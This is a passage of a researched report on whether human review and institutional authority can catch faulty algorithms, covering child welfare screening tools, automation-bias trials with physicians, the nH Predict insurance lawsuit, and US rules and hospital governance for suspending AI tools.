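The agency was replacing the tool, so this was a withdrawal, although Wyden spoke of "pausing" it. Oregon did pause another algorithm, a pilot to help decide when foster children could return to their families, because its data were inadequate. Sunderland said the pilot was not expected to resume soon.

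Oregon may have given up some accuracy. Allegheny County claims that its tool outperformed Structured Decision Making at identifying the highest-risk cases, but the county was defending its own choice, and Oregon's tool was not identical. Allegheny kept its tool, which the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still describes as in use.

### Experiments with wrong medical advice

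Randomised trials avoid a weakness of the Allegheny study because researchers choose which advice to corrupt and know the right answer, but the trials' results are less encouraging.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the physicians and, for the other half, inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

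Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those exposed to errors in the advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

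The averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases and the whole unadjusted difference came from the three altered ones, physicians scored about 23 points lower on those three. But the comparison group had good AI advice, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of that help, and the trial cannot show how either group would have done without AI. Both groups took the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the problem but not whether it reduced it. The groups differed only in the inserted errors, so the trial could not test whether explanations help. The trial was also small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.

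Researchers have since begun to test remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. One group received a nudge intended to make physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. A nudge that only made them more suspicious could also lead them to reject correct advice.

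An earlier and larger experiment did include a comparison without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from patient descriptions and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

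Some participants also saw an explanation, an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. With explanations, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased model lowered it by 9.1. The explanations reduced the biased model's harm to accuracy by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the highlighted areas had little to do with the patient's illness, and many participants still followed the prediction.

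Without explanations, a misleading prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. By a rough calculation, clinicians would on average do better without a tool that behaved like the biased model in more than about one case in five. A hospital would need to know how often its tool behaves that way to decide whether to pause it.

### Why the hotline staff did better

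The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with the 30 to 60 minutes a hotline report takes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. The physicians worked from written case descriptions, so they could consult other diagnostic resources but could not examine the patient or ask another question.

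Hotline staff had better independent evidence than users in the Pakistani trial. They had spoken to the person making the report and could open the same records that the tool was misreading. A low score looks obviously wrong beside a long list of earlier investigations. The errors in the Pakistani trial were clinically significant, but they appeared in written diagnostic advice, which can make a mistake sound plausible. A score alone contains no argument that could persuade the user. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that explaining each score might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

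Experience probably mattered as well. Many of the hotline staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues did. If experience helps staff catch faults, an agency could lose some of that protection as its experienced staff leave, even though the written power to override stays the same.

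The size of the error matters too. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Among users like these, a fault that turns a 13 into a 10 may do little harm, but one that turns it into a 20 is more dangerous.

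The results also differ partly because the studies measured success differently. The trials counted wrong diagnoses, while the Allegheny study tested whether staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones. Staff could pass that test and still make many mistakes. It can both be true that people with time, experience and their own evidence correct many errors, and that trained professionals without them follow bad advice.

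### Should institutions rely on individual review?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks institutions rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools seem legitimate. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the frontline user who makes the final decision, and that user then takes the blame for failures that the agency or the developer caused.

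Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

Allegheny County's reply to the Carnegie Mellon research resembles the defence that Green describes. According to Ho and Burke, officials called the findings "hypothetical" and noted that staff could always override the tool. Staff did keep the tool from widening the racial gap in investigation rates, but they did not narrow it. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the county would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of others. With staff making the decisions, it investigated 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before the tool arrived. A later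 evaluation commissioned by the county, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the county introduced the tool and related policy changes.

In medicine, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) similarly argues that having clinicians review AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

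Participants in the experiments can reject advice without writing a justification or risking a lawsuit, but a doctor in a clinic may recognise a wrong output and still find it safer to go along with it. Overriding also took more effort in the Allegheny reports that showed a hint of automation bias, because they carried a flag that only a supervisor could set aside, although 41 cases are too few to establish the cause.

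The best argument for relying on frontline users is that nobody else can act in time for the person concerned. Fogliato and colleagues argue that technical faults are always possible and any statistical model will make errors, so designers should make it easier for people to recognise and correct them. Approval before launch would not have removed this need in Allegheny County. The county commissioned an ethical review, held public meetings and, immediately before launch, checked that its live system produced the same scores as the researchers' version. The fault still appeared when the tool began to process incomplete data from real calls. While it lasted, a child with a falsely low score depended on a call worker to consider more than the score.

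That reply justifies keeping the power to override, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence that the power works. Allegheny obtained such evidence only by accident, after thousands of families had received wrong scores. An agency could test its staff beforehand by giving them old cases with altered scores, which would put no child at risk. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse, so the results might not carry over to real calls.

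## Insurance coverage decisions and the nH Predict algorithm

An employer can formally allow staff to override an algorithm but penalise them for doing so. Patients' families and journalists have alleged that this happened with nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which reviews such care for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth through a subsidiary in 2020.

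### How naviHealth staff used the estimate

A patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation, for example after a serious fracture. nH Predict compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The algorithm estimates how long the patient will stay, what therapy they will need, how much function they may regain and what help they will need afterwards.

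The fullest account of the workflow comes from UnitedHealth Group itself, in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it. About 1,500 nurses and therapists work as care coordinators, following patients during their stays. nH Predict helps them choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. The coordinator then either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only people who can end coverage.

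A coordinator can depart from the nH Predict estimate by continuing to approve coverage past the predicted discharge date, and a medical director can do so by approving a stay that a coordinator has referred. The patient's own doctor can recommend more care but cannot approve payment for it.

The estimate could affect coverage even if nobody treated it as a decision. An early predicted discharge is likely to bring an early review, and coverage can end at each review. Coordinators can change the review date, so the size of this effect depends on how freely they do so.

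naviHealth also reviews some requests before a patient enters a facility. UnitedHealth's brief claims that medical directors have "never relied" on nH Predict to refuse these requests, but the declaration it cites, by naviHealth vice president Allysia Druga, does not go that far. Druga declares, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. She also says that from 2019 its reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred one of these requests to a medical director, and that naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. That change was a restriction, since naviHealth kept the tool for reviewing stays already under way. Druga gives no reason for it.

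At least one medical director cited the estimate. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records about a patient named Walter, who was insured by Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. nH Predict had estimated that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before she was denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that number, claimed that she had sufficiently recovered, and asserted that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The records show that the estimate was part of the argument for ending her coverage, but not that it decided the outcome.

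### A target that makes overrides costly

STAT reported that naviHealth's managers set targets for keeping stays close to the algorithm's estimates. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says the target was to stay within 3% of the projected days, later narrowed to less than 1%. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls 1% an overall target and says that employees who did not keep to the estimates risked being fired. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the 1% target to 2023 and attributes it to internal documents. These accounts all appear to rely on STAT's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

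UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. A naviHealth spokesman, Aaron Albright, told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company does not use them to make coverage decisions. These statements do not settle whether the targets existed, because a company can call an estimate a guide and still judge its staff by how closely they follow it.

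For a stay like Walter's, 1% of the estimate is about four hours and 3% is half a day. Nobody could meet that margin for every patient, so the target makes sense only as an average over many stays. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with an estimate of 16.6 days, or 332 days in total. A 1% margin gives her about three spare days for all of them. If one patient needs an extra week, she has the authority to approve it, but she will miss the target unless other patients leave before their estimates.

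She would usually miss the 1% target even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose that patients' actual needs vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). The standard deviation of the average for 20 patients would then be 8/√20, or 1.8 days, which is 11% of 16.6 days. If she let every patient stay exactly as long as they needed, the average would fall within 1% of the estimate only about 7% of the time. A team with 1,000 patients would meet the target about half the time. To meet it reliably, staff would have to adjust stays to fit the estimates.

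The published accounts do not explain how managers applied an overall target to each employee, so it is unclear how much pressure individuals felt. Because coordinators cannot deny coverage, UnitedHealth can reasonably reply that a target for them might produce more referrals without any wrongful denials, provided that medical directors judge each case afresh. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, STAT found that the directors did not do so, and that they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

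A target like this would also hide the algorithm's errors from the people with institutional authority. If staff adjust stays to match the estimates, the estimates will look accurate and overrides will be rare. UnitedHealth has an internal AI Review Board, but a board that compared predicted stays with actual ones could not tell whether the algorithm had predicted them well or staff had made them match. It would need to know what happened to patients after they left, or have outside clinicians judge when they were ready to leave.

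### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that patients and families filed in November 2023.

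*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) and its supporting memorandum allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict dictate coverage and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. They also allege that UnitedHealth cut off coverage for another patient, Frank Perry, during four admissions, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days.

UnitedHealthcare calls the allegations unfounded and says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both are based on the company's policy documents, which promise that "clinical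 services staff" and "physicians" will make coverage decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs could win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. These records should show whether the reported targets existed and what happened to staff who missed them. The judge rejected UnitedHealth's argument that performance measures for coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the algorithm's design and the AI Review Board's oversight of it, but not the source code. The judge left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage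 decisions for later.

The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The plaintiffs say the rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. The judge used the report to explain why the documents were relevant and made no finding about what caused the increase. UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's staff, procedures and algorithm together, so the increase alone cannot show how much the algorithm contributed.

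By August 2026, the plaintiffs were arguing that members had overpaid for insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the review it had promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's list of major filings records an amended answer from UnitedHealth on 4 September and a new scheduling order on 18 September. It shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

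### Why 90% is not the algorithm's error rate

The 90% error rate that many social media posts attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that UnitedHealth loses more than 90% of appeals over claim denials and more than 80% of appeals over refusals made before care begins. These rates cover only the denials that were appealed, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

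Suppose that UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials and patients appealed 0.2% of them, or 200. If 90% of the appeals succeeded, the company reversed 180 denials. Nobody tested the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

The 200 are also unlikely to be typical. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate, but the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all, which could lower it. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth grants any appeal that reaches a late stage so that nobody completes the process and gains the right to sue. If that is true, some reversals reflect legal tactics and are weak evidence of whether the denial was right.

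Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would not measure nH Predict's errors. The algorithm estimates a number of days of care, and a denial is a later decision that may rest on other grounds. The count would also omit estimates that were too long, because patients do not appeal extra coverage.

High reversal rates are not peculiar to naviHealth either, as figures collected by HEALTH CARE un-covered show.

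| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth post-acute care, as alleged in the lawsuit | About 0.2% of patients | About 90% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% |
| Skilled nursing stays examined by federal investigators | Not given | About 95% |
| Requests handled by naviHealth | Not given | 97% |

The gap between 95% and 97% is too small to blame on nH Predict. Plans across the industry may be issuing many denials they cannot defend, which would be more worrying. To find out, a plan or regulator would have to ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

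A successful appeal restores coverage for one patient. An insurer can grant nearly every appeal instead of fixing its review process, and this costs the insurer little when few patients appeal.

### Medicare's rules for private plans

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, published stricter rules for Medicare Advantage plans in April 2023, effective for coverage from January 2024. A plan must base a decision about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a case before the plan refuses care as medically unnecessary.

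CMS addressed a situation very close to the nH Predict dispute in a February 2024 memo to plans. It said that plans may use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and establish that the patient no longer qualifies.

These rules mainly protect the individual decision, but they also give institutions some authority. Each plan must have a committee, led by a medical director, that approves its policies for reviewing care and re-examines them every year. The committee could restrict a tool by refusing to approve a policy that depends on it. CMS can audit a plan, fine it, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract. CMS would have to use these powers to pressure the insurer if it wanted a particular algorithm switched off.

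naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for requests made before admission one month after CMS published the rules. The timing is suggestive, but Druga's declaration does not connect the two events. The rules would not necessarily remove the pressure on coordinators. A plan could have a physician review every refusal and still judge its coordinators by length of stay.

### California's SB 1120

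California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

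The law provides for both individual override and institutional control more explicitly than the Medicare rules do. Insurers must periodically review a tool's performance and let state regulators inspect the tool. The Department of Managed Health Care, which licenses most of the state's health plans, can fine a plan or order it to stop a violation. Such an order could require a plan to restrict or pause a tool for all its members.

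SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, which is also why Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit. A law that requires a clinician to decide also cannot ensure that the clinician rejects wrong advice, since trained physicians often follow it in experiments even when there is no penalty for rejecting it.

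### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

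CMS allows only licensed clinicians to decide that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria. It also lets the treating doctor resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a reviewer. The doctor can also skip advance approval and provide the treatment, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS has more direct authority here than over a private plan's software, because the companies work for it. It can audit their decisions and remove a company from the test. It can also change or end the programme, and the law on such tests requires it to do so unless it expects the programme to save money without harming care or to improve care without costing more.

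The payment terms could weaken the clinicians' independence. CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for quality and speed. Reviewers can approve any request that meets the criteria, but the company earns less when they approve a service it might have refused. The company's incentive does not prove that managers press individual reviewers to refuse care. To detect such pressure, CMS would need to examine the companies' staff targets as well as their refusals.

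## Who can suspend an AI tool in a US hospital

A US hospital can usually stop using an AI tool at its own sites, and the supplier can switch the tool off for every customer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a supplier to recall clinical software only if the software legally counts as a medical device, which depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice for themselves.

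### When clinical software is a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Such software includes alerts, reminders and diagnostic suggestions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all of them:

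1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

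For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

Many hospital tools fail an earlier criterion, so they are devices whether or not review is possible. Software that looks for tumours in a scan is a device because it analyses an image. Software that interprets continuous readings from a sensor on a patient's chest is also a device, because repeated measurements form a pattern. A blood pressure reading that a nurse takes on a routine round generally does not form a pattern.

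The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Under the current version, software that gives only one recommendation fails the third criterion, because the FDA treats a single specific answer as a directive. But the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance gives examples of software that this exception does not cover.

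| Software the FDA would leave alone | Change that would bring it back under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
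| Drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | It also analyses PET scans |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | It analyses the image itself |

None of these examples concerns sepsis, but the 24-hour limit suggests that the FDA would regard a warning of sepsis within six hours as a device function, even if the software used only ordinary patient records. One product can also combine device and non-device functions, so two alerts in the same record system may differ in legal status.

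The FDA's power to recall devices does not cover software that meets all four criteria. Software that the agency treats leniently is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy and act against it. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are set by statute, so only Congress can change them.

The fourth criterion has a sensible purpose. A doctor who can see that a reminder comes from a published guideline, and which test result triggered it, can judge it much as she would a textbook. Requiring FDA clearance for every such reminder would be expensive and would probably protect few patients.

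But the criterion covers what the software is intended to let clinicians do, which may differ from what they actually do. In the chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Even a careful review protects only one patient from a software fault that can affect thousands. In effect, the law removes the power to recall the software on the grounds that clinicians can override it.

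### Corrections and recalls

When an AI tool is a medical device, its manufacturer normally starts any recall. The manufacturer can remove the product, or correct it by repairing, adjusting or relabelling it where it is in use. A software fault usually calls for a correction, since the manufacturer can send an update or warn hospitals not to use a particular feature. If the correction is meant to reduce a risk to health, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA then classifies the recall by severity, with Class I, the most serious, meaning a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

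The FDA can also act against a manufacturer's wishes. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, if the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering the manufacturer a hearing, the agency can extend the order to require a recall. This is the closest federal law comes to pausing a device at every hospital, although each hospital still has to stop using it.

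These powers depend on information from hospitals. A hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. A false alert that a nurse dismisses causes neither. A tool could waste hours of nursing time every day, or nearly harm several patients, without the hospital having to report it.

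If software falls outside the definition of a medical device, other hospitals may not hear about a fault. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance from the hospital accreditor Joint Commission and the industry coalition CHAI, recommends that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. Reporting is voluntary and does not identify the hospital. A report could warn a hospital in another state about a faulty tool, but it would not oblige anyone to switch the tool off.

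*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, describes federal oversight as divided among the FDA, the health department's civil rights office and the office that certifies health record software. It adds that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside any federal regulation. The hospital or the supplier decides whether to suspend these tools.

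### What CHAI and the Joint Commission ask of hospitals

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, released eight governance playbooks on 27 May 2026. CHAI (2026) describes them as "baseline controls" that each organisation should interpret in its own context. Five days later, the Joint Commission, the largest US healthcare accreditor, launched a voluntary certification that the playbooks are meant to help hospitals achieve. The Joint Commission (2026) says the certification does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital has shown that it has a system for managing its AI tools, but any of those tools may still be inaccurate.

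CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to health centres in New York, outlines the playbooks. The table compares that outline with the earlier joint guidance, on which CHAI and the Joint Commission based the playbooks and the certification.

| Question | CHAI's outline of the playbooks | Joint guidance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How does a concern move upwards? | Define escalation paths, override paths and decision rights | Report adverse events and continuing errors to leadership and vendors |
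| Who receives it? | A governance lead or chief AI officer, and a committee | One or more designated people responsible for AI safety issues |
| What triggers action? | Performance alerts and "clear decommission criteria" | Unsafe advice, biased outputs or a sharp decline after an update should be recorded as safety events |
| Who may suspend a tool? | No mention of suspension | No mention |
| What do staff use instead? | No mention | No mention |
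| What must happen before it returns? | No mention | No mention |

*From AI Principles to Governed Practice*, a post on the Substack newsletter p4sc4l, gives a more demanding account of the playbooks. It says their lesson is that organisations need named recipients, defined triggers, deadlines and "authority to suspend tools". The post's byline is ChatGPT-5.5, so it is weak evidence of what the playbooks require. CHAI's outline supports only parts of this account. Its "decision rights" could include a right to suspend, and because the outline is a summary, it may omit requirements that are in the playbooks. But a hospital could follow every heading in the outline and still not know who may switch off a tool outside working hours.

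The certification covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and training. It lets each hospital decide who holds authority. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that his team had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance body but decided against it because, in a very small hospital, the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler and draw blood.

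That is a good reason not to require a large committee, but it doesn't justify leaving the power to suspend unassigned, since even a clinic with ten employees can write down the names of one person and a deputy. The flexibility may even hurt small organisations most, because they have fewer people who would know what to do without a written rule.

Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, became the first certified health system in late July 2026 and received its certificate within three weeks. Joel Klein, its chief digital officer, said in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* that the surveyor examined an inventory of tools and how the system evaluated and scored their risks, and asked about the protection of patient data. He did not mention any test of whether staff could shut a tool down. However, one eligibility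 rule requires a health system with several parts to have a single body that manages and governs AI, so a nurse's concern at one hospital can reach people responsible for all 18.

CHAI's risk-scoring tool, like the Cures Act, is based on the assumption that human review lowers a product's risk. Hospitals using it rate each product on several factors, including how many people it could harm and how soon someone could intervene. On "human in the loop", a product is rated low risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts, medium if review is optional, and high if no provider reviews the output.

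Monitoring a product less closely because an expert reviews its output is reasonable if the expert catches most errors. If she doesn't, the hospital may be reducing its monitoring because of a safeguard that isn't working. The rating records only whether review takes place, so a hospital would have to test its reviewers separately.

In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped develop the playbooks, said that participants made sure the playbooks explicitly named nurses among those who should be represented in governance. He also wants end users involved in decisions about whether to keep a technology. A nurse on a governance committee can explain why an alert is failing on the wards, but if the committee cannot suspend the tool, she can only report the problem.

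### From a nurse's report to a suspension

Suppose a nurse notices an alert recommending intravenous fluids for several dialysis patients who should not have them. She overrides it each time, but her concern has to go through several people before the alert can be stopped for everyone.

The nurse may not know that the alert comes from an AI tool. Joyce and colleagues warn that uneven awareness of AI in clinical work leads staff to under-report its errors or attribute them to something else. Patients are even less likely to mention a tool they cannot see. If the nurse reports only "wrong fluid recommended", the safety office may file the event as an ordinary treatment error, and nobody will connect it with the same alert on another ward.

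Some health systems send every safety report that might involve AI to a specialist or a member of the governance staff. Joyce and colleagues also suggest adding an AI flag to existing report forms and a thumbs-down button to the tool. Clicking the button takes seconds, so it could collect many more complaints than a form. But staff could learn little about the cause from a count of clicks, and someone would still have to ask the nurse what she had seen.

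Someone must then be responsible for investigating the nurse's report. Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have a "business owner" who understands the clinical work and a "technology owner" who understands the software. A hospital that buys a tool still needs its own technology owner, and some hospitals appoint someone from the IT department. A searchable inventory should list who is accountable for each product. According to the white paper, hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual tools, so the nurse's report could pass between the ward, the IT department and the supplier without anyone investigating it.

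The people who introduced the tool may also be reluctant to conclude it has failed. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to keep the team that oversees a deployment separate from the team that runs it, with no shared members if possible. This separation is harder in a small hospital, where the same doctor may have chosen the tool, trained the staff and joined the committee.

If the owner agrees that the problem is serious, the governance committee must consider it. If the committee meets once a month, a report that arrives at a random time will wait about 15 days on average. In the earlier example of a tool that produced 1,000 outputs a day, staff missed 60 errors a day after the error rate tripled. Over 15 days they would miss 900 errors, 600 more than at the old rate.

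An immediate pause would prevent all 900, but the hospital would also lose 12,750 correct outputs, so the committee has to weigh the two. It could instead restrict the tool's use for dialysis patients. The hospital could take either step without waiting for the next meeting. It could let one senior clinician on each shift impose a temporary pause that lapses after three days unless the committee confirms it. Staff would sometimes pause a tool that was working well, but the three-day limit would cap the loss.

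Joyce and colleagues propose a broadly similar arrangement, in which significant events go to the governance body and, where warranted, to senior leaders. They also want hospitals to have plans for pausing, refining or decommissioning a tool in an emergency. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient safety organisation, recommends in *AI Governance* that hospitals establish who has control and how escalation works when a tool performs badly, and that they set explicit "go/no-go" thresholds. A threshold saves time because the committee has already agreed what evidence would justify stopping a tool, so staff need only show that the tool has reached the threshold.

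Even a committee that meets promptly may only have the power to advise. Under the joint guidance, the governance structure is responsible for overseeing AI tools and should keep the hospital's board informed, but a committee can do both without being able to stop a tool. If it has to recommend a pause to an executive, the concern must wait for the executive's decision. The executive may also weigh factors that the committee did not, such as the price of the contract or the staff needed to do the work by hand. Joyce and colleagues therefore ask hospitals to state who is accountable for final safety decisions.

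Finally, although Michigan's committee could stop Epic's sepsis alerts without waiting for Epic, a hospital may have no separate switch for a feature that is built into a larger product or runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier is slow to respond, the hospital can only tell its staff to ignore the output. Each clinician must then override the tool individually, and a nurse who missed the email or a temporary doctor on her first shift will still see the recommendation and may follow it.

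The contract should settle who can suspend the tool before the hospital starts using it. CHAI's outline recommends audit rights and exit clauses, but leaving the agreement is a slow and costly way to stop a faulty alert for a week. A right to suspend use immediately, without a penalty and without ending the contract, would work better. CHAI acknowledges that community health centres have little bargaining power with vendors, so they may have to accept the supplier's terms or join with others to negotiate.

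Suspending a tool can also leave staff with work the tool had been doing. If a sepsis alert replaced manual screening by nurses, the hospital needs the old screening form and enough nurses to complete it. If the alert only added a second warning, staff can carry on as before. Hospitals should know which case applies before they need to suspend a tool, because an executive with no fallback may reasonably decide that a poor tool is better than none.

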